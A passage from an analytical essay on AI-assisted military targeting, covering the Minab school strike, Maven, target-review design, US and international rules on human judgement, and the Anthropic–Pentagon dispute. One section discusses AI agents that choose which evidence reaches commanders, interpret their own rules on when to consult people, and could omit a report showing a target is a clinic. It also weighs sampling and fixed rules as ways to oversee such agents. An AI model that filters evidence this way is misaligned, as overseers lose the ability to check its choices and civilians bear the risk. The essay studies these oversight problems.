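Supporters of AI in targeting can accept much of this and still argue that people working alone do worse, since they also misread images, miss reports and get tired. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. In the same article, David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking a target from AI that controls it. Neither man gives error rates.

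The best military evidence in favour of these tools comes from the Air Force's DASH experiment, in which the best tool's plans were valid about twice as often as people's. But the experiment compared tools with people, rather than comparing people's performance with and without tools on the same targets, and the published results do not include how often operators caught the software's bad plans. Maven's detection of a person hiding in bushes in Somalia also supports the tools, but it is only one case.

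Evidence on the other side is no more conclusive. The West Point experiment shows that some people follow bad advice, but Kahn and colleagues do not report whether advice made answers more or less accurate overall. Because the advice was wrong half the time, that comparison would also have been an unfair test of AI. Accidents such as the false report about the ship show that people with AI can make serious mistakes, but not how many they would have made without it. Counting the remaining errors that people could have prevented does not help either because, as Keating notes, automation can reduce errors overall while raising the share attributable to humans. If it cuts errors from 100 to 20, and human lapses account for 15 of those 20, the human share is high but there are far fewer errors.

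Whether review reduces mistakes also depends on which mistakes count. In the example of 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, reviewers might remove 16 wrong targets but also reject 5% of the 950 correct ones, or about 48. Total mistakes would then rise from 50 with the software alone to 82 with review, although wrong strikes would fall from 50 to 34. If hitting a correct target counts as 1 and hitting a wrong one as −4, review raises the total value from 750 to 766, which makes it barely worthwhile. If all 50 errors were catchable, the total would be 862.

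If the reviewers had rejected 7% of the correct targets, the review would have lowered the total, so algorithm aversion matters even to a force whose main worry is civilian harm. But this calculation treats every rejected target as lost, and a headquarters can usually send a doubtful target back for another look. The duty to verify each target would also apply whatever the total was.

A fair test would compare people alone, software alone and people using the software on the same cases. It would establish the correct answers independently, keep errors about as rare as in real use, and count wrong strikes and wrongly rejected targets separately. An armed force could run much of this test on old cases in which it later learned what the suspected target was. No such comparison for target review appears to be public.

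## Designing target review around unreliable data

Nobody has published a test showing which form of target review catches the most errors, so armed forces have to design it from past failures and some arithmetic. US Central Command began doing this after the Minab strike. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven on dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 summary that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

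This account is second-hand and doesn't give the number of bad targets the new checks have caught. Central Command does not appear to have published its own account. Before the strike, some of its staff reportedly believed that Maven already flagged old intelligence, and the changes bring Maven closer to what they expected. But until staff know what share of bad entries Maven flags, they can't tell how much to trust an unflagged entry.

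Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst sees a flag in Maven but nobody fixes the database entry, the next planner to open it will find the old label.

### Age limits on target entries

An age limit on evidence catches entries that were once correct but are now out of date. The software compares the age of the newest evidence for an entry with a limit for that kind of site. If the evidence is too old, the software produces no coordinates until a named person has examined a recent image.

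A block is stronger than a warning, which commanders can bypass, as Common Dreams reports they did before Minab. A commander could still waive the block, but only deliberately and under their own name.

The right age limit for an entry depends on how fast sites change. Suppose 2% of one kind of site turn civilian each year, and a headquarters wants at most 5% of its entries to be wrong for that reason. After t years, 0.98^t of the entries are still right, which falls to 0.95 after about two and a half years. If 5% of sites change each year, the limit should be one year.

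The work takes little time each year if staff spread it over peacetime. If they had to check each of 10,000 fixed sites every two and a half years, they would check 4,000 sites a year. At 20 minutes each, that is about 1,333 hours, less than one analyst's working year. Leaving all 10,000 until a war starts would mean doing over 3,300 hours of checking during the war. Even so, the work has not always been done. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

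The limit has to apply to the date of the evidence, not the date of the last review. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" date would have made the entry look up to date.

### A second source the machine did not use

Wes Bryant advised on targeting and civilian harm at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence until 2025, and had earlier called in thousands of strikes. He told The Intercept (2026) that the first imagery and intelligence on a target are "just the start", and that nobody should attack based only on one agency's image. He also said that operations commonly relied on outdated imagery.

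A second check adds little if it rests on the same faulty entry as the first. The software should therefore record where each piece of evidence came from, and count two reports that trace back to one observation as one source. The reviewer then has to find independent evidence, such as a new image, a public map or a business listing. This may take 15 minutes for a clinic with a public name, but it could take days of drone surveillance for a private house. Some targets will never get a second source.

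If the second source is another AI system, it could share the first one's blind spots. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more broadly that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind Minab, but that AI systems can amplify and institutionalise such failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

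Whether the objection succeeds depends on where the error is. At Minab it was in the data, so even the same image-recognition model might have caught it if someone had given it a recent picture. If the error is in the model, for example because its training images included no barracks in snow, giving it more pictures of a snow-covered barracks won't help, and neither will using a second model trained on the same images.

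A force can measure how often two systems make the same mistakes by testing both on old cases with known answers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the first system gets 50 wrong, and the second, which checks the first, also gets 50 wrong. If their errors were independent, the checker would fail on only two or three of the first system's 50 errors. If it fails on 30, it catches only 20, and its overall accuracy of 95% overstates its value as a check.

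Software that only looks for contradictions between military records would miss any error that all the records share. Central Command's use of more public data partly addresses this problem, because a shop directory does not get its errors from a military database. It is unclear how much of Maven's new checking uses public data and how much only compares military records with each other.

### Doubts that travel with the target

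An analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the people who chose the target. The Los Angeles Times reported this first. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that gives the same account, citing more than two dozen current and former officials. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

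A better system would attach each analyst's doubt about a target to its location, so that anyone who opens any file on that location sees it. Before the target could advance to the next stage, the person approving it would have to accept the doubt or record a reason for rejecting it. The screen should show the analyst's own words, because a language model that condenses 20 reports into a paragraph may leave out the one that contradicts the others. If the person approving the target isn't cleared to see the source, the system could at least show that a doubt exists and whom to ask.

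If 100 of 1,000 targets carried a note and each note took ten minutes to answer, the extra work would be about 17 hours. The bigger risk is that people stop reading the notes because too many are trivial. A headquarters could reduce that risk by recording which kinds of note turn out to be right and showing those first.

Linking the databases properly will take longer. The main database's replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems with the system. In the meantime, reviewers could search every intelligence tool by coordinates before approving a fixed target. This is clumsy, but it would probably have turned up the 2019 note.

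### Systems that abstain when unsure

Developers can let a classifier abstain on some images, which means it gives them no label and passes them to a person.

How often the system should abstain depends on the loss from delaying for a check. Suppose a commander gains 1 from hitting a military object and loses 4 from hitting a civilian one, and a check would establish which it is but lose c through delay. If p is the probability that the object is military, striking at once has an expected value of 5p − 4 and holding fire has a value of 0. Checking first has an expected value of p − c, because the commander then strikes only if the object is military. Checking is therefore the best choice when p is between c and 1 − c/4.

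For a fixed building, c might be 0.1, so a person should review any target identified with between 10% and 97.5% confidence. For a launcher that is about to drive away, c might be 0.6, which narrows the range to between 60% and 85%. At c = 0.8, the range disappears. Software that uses one confidence threshold for both will either pass too many buildings without review or hold too many launchers for it. The legal duty to verify targets applies in both cases, whatever the result of the calculation.

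Having a model withhold a label when its confidence is low doesn't work if the confidence score is wrong. The Air Force's experimental target-recognition program, whose confidence was far higher than its accuracy, would have passed most thresholds. A simpler rule that blocks labels when the sensor's angle is outside the range in the training data would have stopped it. Software can read the angle, sensor and date from the image file, so this kind of check doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

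Operators in the 18th Airborne Corps did something similar by hand when they switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. The drawback is that people are left with the hardest cases. If a system labels 700 of 1,000 images and leaves the other 300 to people, checking those at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, and hard cases may well need longer.

### Workload limits and planted errors

Reviewers also need time, which a workload limit protects. Once a reviewer reaches the limit for a shift, the software sends that reviewer no more targets. A commander who wants to plan more strikes then has to find more reviewers.

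Central Command has instead cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. If each member could examine 24 targets in a 12-hour shift, ten people could examine 240 a day and one person 24. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The comparison is rough because the team's job was not to examine every target.

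Preparation lets each reviewer do more, because one map of a town's clinics and shelters helps with every target in the town. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a civilian harm strategy, adopted by the Pentagon in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians are and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to noncombatants over the following year. These officials were in a good position to judge, though some may have been defending their own work.

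Nobody knows how many targets a reviewer can handle before errors start getting through. Trainers can find out by slipping files with known mistakes into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Giving reviewers more errors to find should also help them stay careful, because people check less carefully when they almost never find anything.

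Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors and also find 16 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were about 20 real errors and the reviewers missed about four. With only 30 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The true catch rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%, so the reviewers may have missed between one and ten real errors.

Some planted files should be internally consistent, so that the database entry, image label and intelligence report all describe a depot and only an outside source shows that the building is a clinic. Reviewers who never look beyond the file will miss the error. Ordinary review statistics omit such errors because nobody finds them.

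Reviewing 30 planted targets at 30 minutes each takes 15 hours. It would be much worse if a planted target reached a pilot, so each one needs a hidden mark that makes the planning software reject it. A force should run the scheme in exercises for a long time before trying it in a war.

### Learning from strikes

Planted errors test reviewers, but they don't measure how many real strikes hit the wrong place. The Minab error became known because the strike killed many children. A wrong strike on an empty warehouse or a family in a remote village might never make the news, so a force that investigates only known disasters will underestimate its error rate.

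The force could instead fully investigate a random sample of strikes. If none of 300 strikes had hit the wrong thing, it could be about 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%. That would still allow up to 130 mistakes across 13,000 targets. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the force would need to investigate about 3,000 strikes and find no errors. It should also sample rejected targets, because otherwise it won't find out when reviewers wrongly turn down military sites.

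These investigations are expensive, and some will fail because the evidence is under rubble in enemy territory. They also need investigators from outside the chain of command that ordered the strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that the Pentagon was slow to examine even the Minab school strike. If the Pentagon had sampled strikes at random and recorded which used AI, it could also have tested the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate, for which Shabibi found no evidence.

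### A pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. The law of war already requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) notes in its analysis of Minab. A pause rule would extend this narrower duty to other targets that staff had chosen in the same way.

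After Minab, commanders could have suspended strikes on fixed sites whose records were old while continuing to attack launchers that were firing. A first look at those sites could have taken as little as a day, so the pause need not have lasted long.

The enemy might also invent a massacre to trigger a pause, or use a pause to move equipment out of the buildings on the list. Requiring solid proof would reduce the risk of pausing over a false report, but the Pentagon's first two reviews of Minab took up to a week, during which any similar errors could have led to more strikes. It is probably better to act on credible early evidence and lift the pause quickly if the report turns out to be false. A false alarm would then delay strikes on buildings that mostly can't move by a day or so.

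There is little evidence of how such a rule would work, but the present system is slow. A UN investigation found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime, according to Shrivastav. But the UN can't make the Pentagon audit its target list. About two dozen senators were still asking in July what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a recurrence, in a letter quoted by Egypt Independent. Central Command's changes to Maven became public in September, almost seven months after the strike.

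### Judging the whole arrangement

These measures mostly concern statements that are true or false, such as whether a building is a barracks. Pfaff is more worried about plans and forecasts. People often trust a machine because it has been right before, an approach he calls "reliabilist". This approach works much less well for a plan than for a classifier's label. A successful plan may rest on a chance correlation, so the outcome is a poor test of the plan's quality.

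Results from a few operations are a poor test of which AI system plans better. Suppose one system's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 40%, and a headquarters tries each system in ten operations. The worse system will match or beat the better one about 24% of the time. Few forces fight even ten comparable operations before the enemy, the aims or the software change.

Officers might instead trust a plan because it matches their experience, but Pfaff warns that this can reinforce their biases. He proposes supplementing these approaches by judging how well the whole system of people, software, data and procedures fits its operating environment. He divides this judgement into three parts.

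Representational fit is the extent to which a system makes the battlefield easier to understand. A map that shows a ten-year-old label in the same colour as this morning's radar track has poor representational fit.

A system has inferential fit if it helps people form and test plausible explanations. In Pfaff's example, software flags armoured vehicles in a valley that are too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Staff suspect a feint, or a formation protecting something valuable such as air defences. They set the model to look for radio signals and supply lorries that would support either idea, and it also searches earlier reports for a precedent. A system that only reported "attack likely, 70%" would help them much less with this reasoning.

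Adaptive fit is about whether decisions improve through feedback. Pfaff argues that advantage in war comes from adapting faster than the enemy, not just deciding faster.

The framework suits Minab well. An analyst had seen the changes and the databases carried warnings, so several parts of the system had worked. The system as a whole failed because this information never changed the decision. But explaining outcomes by fit can become circular if people infer fit from victory.

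Assessments of fit would be more useful with measures that staff could collect before knowing who won. For representational fit, staff could record how often reviewers can say how old the evidence on their screen is. For inferential fit, they could record the share of planted, internally consistent errors that reviewers catch. For adaptive fit, they could count the days between someone noticing an error and the database being changed. At Minab, the change took more than six years and came after the strike.

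### What the purchasing rules require

Many of these measures are software features, so the Pentagon has to ask for them when it buys the software. It buys software mainly through the Software Acquisition Pathway. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the pathway's planning phase. At each point where a programme office has to write a document or make a decision, they assessed whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what AI needs.

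The pathway requires strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support. It handles cybersecurity and step-by-step delivery well, but Lugo and Davis found weak or missing instructions on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain, and handling performance drift. Guidance on human oversight is spread across supplementary documents rather than built into the pathway's own documents and decision points. Programme offices therefore depend on local interpretation, which varies.

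The Pentagon has written about human oversight, but a programme office could apparently complete its planning without specifying how long a reviewer needs per target or what happens to old entries. The study applied the rules as of November 2025 to a hypothetical programme, so it can't show how often real offices omit these details, and a careful office may include them anyway. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the existing documents, which seems more practical than creating a separate system. For example, a test strategy could require that, before the software reaches a headquarters, testers plant errors and measure how many are caught.

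### One old entry goes through the review

A hypothetical building in a port town is now a dialysis clinic, and a phone company owns the mast that is still on its roof. A ten-year-old database entry lists the building as a naval communications post, and a classifier working from an old image labels it "military" with 91% confidence.

If 2% of such sites become civilian each year, the entry alone implies an 82% chance that the building is military. A commander who requires at least an 80% chance would approve the strike. The classifier's score should not raise the 82% estimate, because the image is as old as the entry.

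Suppose that what the new image shows is four times as likely at a civilian building as at a military one, the public listing is 20 times as likely, and the analyst's note is five times as likely. Each finding divides the odds that the building is military by its own ratio.

| Step | Working time | Finding | Chance the building is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Under a second | Evidence is ten years old and the limit is two and a half, so the software blocks the coordinates | 82% |
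| Recent image, viewed without the classifier's label | 20 minutes | The fence has gone and civilian cars are parked outside | 53% |
| AI comparison of old and new images | 2 minutes | The software marks the missing fence but abstains on the building's use | 53% |
| Public map and business listing | 15 minutes | A dialysis clinic has used the address for five years | 5% |
| Search of other intelligence tools by location | 5 minutes | An analyst noted daily ambulances four years ago | 1% |
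| Correction | 10 minutes | Staff correct the database and propose the clinic for the no-strike list | 1% |

The age limit stops the target first. The new image then lowers the odds below the commander's threshold, and the public listing nearly settles the matter. The reviewer still continues, so that the next planner doesn't find the same wrong entry. The AI comparison doesn't change the odds because it shows the same missing fence the reviewer has already seen.

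The whole review takes 52 minutes of work. If no recent image existed, a satellite or drone would have to take one, which might add a day or more of waiting. Reviewing 1,000 targets this thoroughly would take about 867 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 72 people. Most of this work could be done long before a war. The people doing the check that Albergotti describes, 24 to 48 hours before a strike, would then only have to look for recent changes.

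If the clinic were too new to appear in any listing and nobody had written a note, the chance that the building was military would stay at 53%. The mast alone would not be enough to advance the target, so it would go back for surveillance. If the building were still a naval post, and the new image showed guards and military lorries, each four times as likely at a military site, the chance would rise to about 95%. The target would then go on to the lawyers and the casualty estimate.

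Reviewers have no time for most of these steps when a target is a launcher that is about to move. They would have to rely on whatever others had already prepared, such as a current map of nearby civilians and a classifier that abstains on images unlike its training data.

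## Who holds the authority to decide

Engagement authority is the formal power to order or permit a particular attack. A reviewer may discover that a building is a clinic, but someone still needs the power to call off the strike. Senior people can write rules in advance for a machine to carry out, a headquarters can approve each target, or a junior leader can decide on the spot. If judgement becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier to obtain, as Goldfarb and Lindsay argue, it matters a great deal who exercises that judgement and what they can see at the time.

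### Missile defence, a planned strike and a patrol

If a ship's radar detects eight missiles 25 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, they will arrive in 100 seconds. An officer who takes 15 seconds to approve each interception would need 120 seconds to approve all eight, which is too long. The captain therefore has to do most of the judging beforehand, by deciding when to switch the defences to automatic, which area they cover and what they may fire at. This can work because radar provides good data on speed, height and course, and the goal of keeping missiles away from the ship hardly changes from minute to minute.

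If the rules for automatic fire relied on speed alone, the system could shoot down an airliner, which also cruises at about 250 metres per second. Height and course help to distinguish airliners from threats, and an officer can turn off automatic fire when civilian traffic approaches. But a last-minute human decision isn't always safer. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their own system had identified correctly.

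A planned strike on a bridge is better suited to approval at headquarters. Officers there have time to think, and the relevant data comes from imagery, intercepted calls, legal notes and other units' plans, which no single aircrew could see together. The goal is also less settled, because the bridge may be worth more intact if friendly troops will need it next week. Headquarters can weigh these things only if its records are current and people who know the area can correct them. At Minab, officers had the authority to reject the target but were apparently looking at an outdated record.

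A patrol depends on facts that a headquarters may learn too late or not at all. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives the example of a child crouched beside a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers on the street can watch how the child and the people nearby behave. They also need a purpose clear enough to apply without asking for instructions, such as keeping the road open without alienating the town.

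A commander on the scene can still make a bad decision. In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos apparently didn't know the position of friendly troops, which a shared map might have shown him. Local judgement works better when headquarters tells people on the ground what they can't see for themselves.

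A military can let more people stop an attack than can start one. For a strike on a fixed building, it could require approval from headquarters and also let the analyst, the lawyer or the pilot halt the strike, since a mistaken halt usually causes only a delay. The same arrangement would be dangerous for a ship's missile defence, because one mistaken halt could let a missile sink the ship.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

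*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires the U.S. Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The department must also test the systems under realistic conditions and establish training and doctrine for them. According to the department's summary, people who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

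This sentence requires the weapon to be designed to allow human judgement, but it does not require a person to approve each target. A captain who sets the limits for automatic missile defence could be exercising an appropriate level of judgement. Defense One's description of US policy, under which people must select all targets, is stricter than this wording.

Some autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 version clarified which ones. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

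The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels", remains vague. The Arms Control Association noted that the new version again failed to explain it, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. The vagueness is useful in practice because no single level would suit both a missile defence system and a drone searching a town, but it also allows a programme office to choose a low level and call it appropriate. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

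Decision-support systems seem to fall mostly outside the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*. The 2023 version excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", a general exclusion missing from the corresponding list in the 2012 version. Maven recommends targets and passes on orders, but it does not carry out strikes itself. The directive may therefore cover a guided missile but not the software that recommended its target. That would leave out the systems that have most influenced recent American targeting.

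The 2023 version was apparently still in force in July 2026, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for the definitions to be updated. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised it since.

### NATO, meaningful human control and the United Nations

NATO's principles for AI in defence, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as quoted in an article on the Australian Army's website The Cove. Unlike the American directive, they apply to decision-support systems, because they cover AI in defence generally. But they don't specify how much the person responsible must know about a target before approving it.

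"Meaningful human control" is the more demanding phrase, at least as campaigners use it. The Cove reports that 42 states advocated it in a joint statement to UN experts in September 2025. Australia, which has co-sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain, was not among them. The two camps overlap. Britain, a NATO member, requires "appropriate human oversight", but its wider defence framework also refers to meaningful human control.

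Human Rights Watch would apply the standard to decision support too, and says the speed and scale of a system's output should stay within what its users can mentally handle. A commander who gives reviewers seven minutes per target could defend this as an appropriate level of judgement, especially if nobody has measured how many errors the reviewers miss. Under the Human Rights Watch standard, the commander would first have to show that seven minutes is enough.

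In practice, the software may matter more than the wording of a standard. The Cove points out that Australian commanders working with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into its targeting tool. For example, an Australian officer cannot apply a stricter rule about old evidence if the American tool doesn't show the evidence's date.

The UN expert group's draft text of December 2025 refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the competing terms. Davidovic (2026) notes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that governments have negotiated this text for years and that every version has referred to human judgement or control. She also sees growing agreement that people could exercise this judgement before they deploy a weapon, which would leave room for autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

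Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a system like Maven, because a person formally approves the attack. Human Rights Watch has asked governments for a separate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have rules and safeguards in place.

### Do AI agents displace human judgement?

Formal approval may mean little if software has already made the decisions that matter. Davidovic argues that this happens when armed forces use certain AI agents to combine intelligence and manage a battle. These agents are language models connected to memory and to tools such as databases and sensors.

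In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks an AI agent to work out which of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent detects a bit of blue on three cameras that matches the hostage's clothing, then reports the most likely truck and explains why. Older software could not have done this unless somebody had programmed the goal in advance.

Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful, and argues that each of them also moves decisions away from people:

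- **Initiative:** The agent decides when it has enough evidence, when to send another sensor and when to ask a person.
- **Interpretation:** It reconciles reports that conflict, and also interprets its own instructions, including any rule about when to consult somebody.
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** It divides the commander's intent into smaller goals and changes their order as the situation changes.
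- **Memory:** Its past observations affect later decisions. If it recalls that shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, it may accept a less certain identification next time.

Her minimum standard is that human judgement should form part of an ordinary explanation of why an attack happened, which a signature alone does not ensure. She compares an approving officer who sees only the evidence an agent has selected to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the police's choice of evidence best explains the mistake.

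The comparison also reveals a difficulty, because the police in it are human. Commanders have always relied on staff who decide which reports reach them, and few people would conclude that commanders exercise no judgement as a result. With an AI agent, however, nobody may be able to answer for the selection. A commander can ask an intelligence officer why a report was left out, and can discipline an officer who hid it. An agent can also give a reason, but the reason may not match how it made the selection.

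It is also unclear how widely armed forces use such agents. Davidovic discusses Lattice, a battle-management platform made by Anduril, but says there is no public evidence that it runs on a language-model agent. But the Pentagon clearly wants such agents. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it called for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and soon afterwards its innovation unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

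### Judgement before use and supervision during it

One reply to Davidovic is that people exercise judgement when they build and test the agent. She accepts that nobody has to approve every step, but argues that an agent's shifting goals and memory put the outcome too far from anything its developers or commanders intended.

In missile defence, the captain's decision explains an interception if the captain has authorised automatic fire at fast, low objects in one sector and testers have tried the system on such objects. This explanation works less well for an agent with a broad goal and a choice of methods, because tests can't cover most of the situations it will meet.

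An agent's memory also complicates testing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a lawsuit over Claude, it is undisputed that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each one before use. This makes a test of the model more informative, but an agent built on the same model can still treat a truck differently in June than in March because its memory has grown. A force could repeat the tests with the current memory loaded, or reset the memory regularly, which would make the agent more predictable but somewhat less useful.

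Another reply is that people can supervise agents in real time. Davidovic thinks agents process far too much for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need another agent. The person would then be judging whether the second agent works properly, rather than whether the target is right.

One possible compromise is for a supervisor to read a random sample of the reports an agent leaves out. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 reports about a building and passes on ten, and one of the 990 it leaves out shows that the building is a clinic. A supervisor who reads 50 of those 990 at random has about a 5% chance of finding it. If the agent makes the same kind of mistake on 100 targets, and the supervisor samples 50 reports for each, the chance of catching at least one mistake is over 99%. So sampling can reveal that an agent is unreliable, but it will rarely prevent a mistaken strike on a particular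 building.

Fixed rules could protect individual targets better. Davidovic recommends keeping some of the controls outside the language model. For example, ordinary software could forward every report containing words such as "school", "clinic" or "ambulance" in its original wording. This would cause false alarms and miss reports that use other words, but it would prevent the agent from leaving out a report about ambulances as unimportant.

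Davidovic's argument is strongest where an agent chooses the evidence and an officer approves the result without seeing anything else, and weaker where the officer has an independent source and the time to use it. She considers a ban unrealistic and instead wants governments to stop relying on human judgement as the main safeguard where it has no real effect. Human Rights Watch has similar worries but wants armed forces to stop using AI this way until they can restore that judgement.

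### The case for letting machines decide

Speed is the most familiar reason to let a machine select and engage targets. The Cove describes an imagined officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's model with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has never met the analysts who spent 16 hours studying the target, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to speak. The officer's approval may add very little in these conditions. If so, removing it would save the force 90 seconds and might lose only the appearance of control.

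Another reason to let a drone decide for itself is that an enemy can jam the link to its operator, so that nobody can approve the attack. A jammer can defeat a drone that always turns back when it loses the link, but it is much less useful against one that can finish the attack alone.

Machines also don't get frightened or tired. Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had already taken casualties when he gave the order to fire. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. An autonomous weapon has no life to protect, so it could in principle wait longer than a soldier before firing at someone who might be a civilian.

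The strength of the argument from speed depends largely on who set the deadline. An incoming missile leaves a ship's crew no choice, but an attacker usually decides when to strike a building. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that uses AI to shorten its own time for verification can't then use the lack of time as an excuse. An officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike on a fixed target should normally refuse and ask for longer. But if the target is about to fire a rocket at a city, refusing may lead to more deaths than approving.

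A commander can partly deal with lost communications by authorising the strike before the drone leaves, with limits on the area, the time and the type of target. This is sensible when the target is a warship on the open sea, but riskier when it is a vehicle in a town, because children may gather around it during a half-hour flight. The limits therefore need to be tighter where the facts change faster, and in many towns the drone should be instructed to abort if the link fails.

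How machines compare with frightened soldiers also depends on whether their errors happen together. Suppose 100 patrols each have a 2% chance of firing at the wrong people. The expected number of mistakes is two, and if the patrols err independently, ten or more would be extremely unlikely. If all 100 instead use the same software, with a 2% chance of a fault that makes every copy fire wrongly that day, the expected number is still two, but there is a 2% chance of 100 mistakes at once. An enemy who discovers the fault can also try to trigger it. However, engineers can repair a software fault in every copy, and there is no equivalent repair for soldiers' fear.

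Ramos would allow autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter, but not in close ground combat, where he argues that AI "structurally cannot replace" human judgement. That is a strong claim about systems that are improving quickly, and his own story shows that human judgement fails too. A better reason for caution is that nobody has published a fair test showing that a machine makes fewer wrong attacks than soldiers in a street full of civilians. Until someone does, soldiers' fear and fatigue are more a reason to give them better warnings than to replace them.

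### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether a company may restrict what armed forces do with its model. The contract terms for Claude had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

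In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for defence, but said that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving these systems, and to help it move to another supplier if it preferred. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that the Pentagon's last proposed wording "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses.

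On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and might disable or alter its model during a war.

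The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found little support for these fears. The restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its terms by technical means or shut down a deployed model. Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

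If Michael's account of the meeting is right, the Pentagon had a reasonable objection to that arrangement, since a commander in a crisis shouldn't have to phone a supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argues more broadly that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. But the Pentagon could have solved this problem by choosing another supplier. Amodei and the court both accepted that it was free to do so, and the lawsuits concern the penalties it imposed.

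Anthropic challenged its designations as a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic out of "a desire to make a public example" of it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

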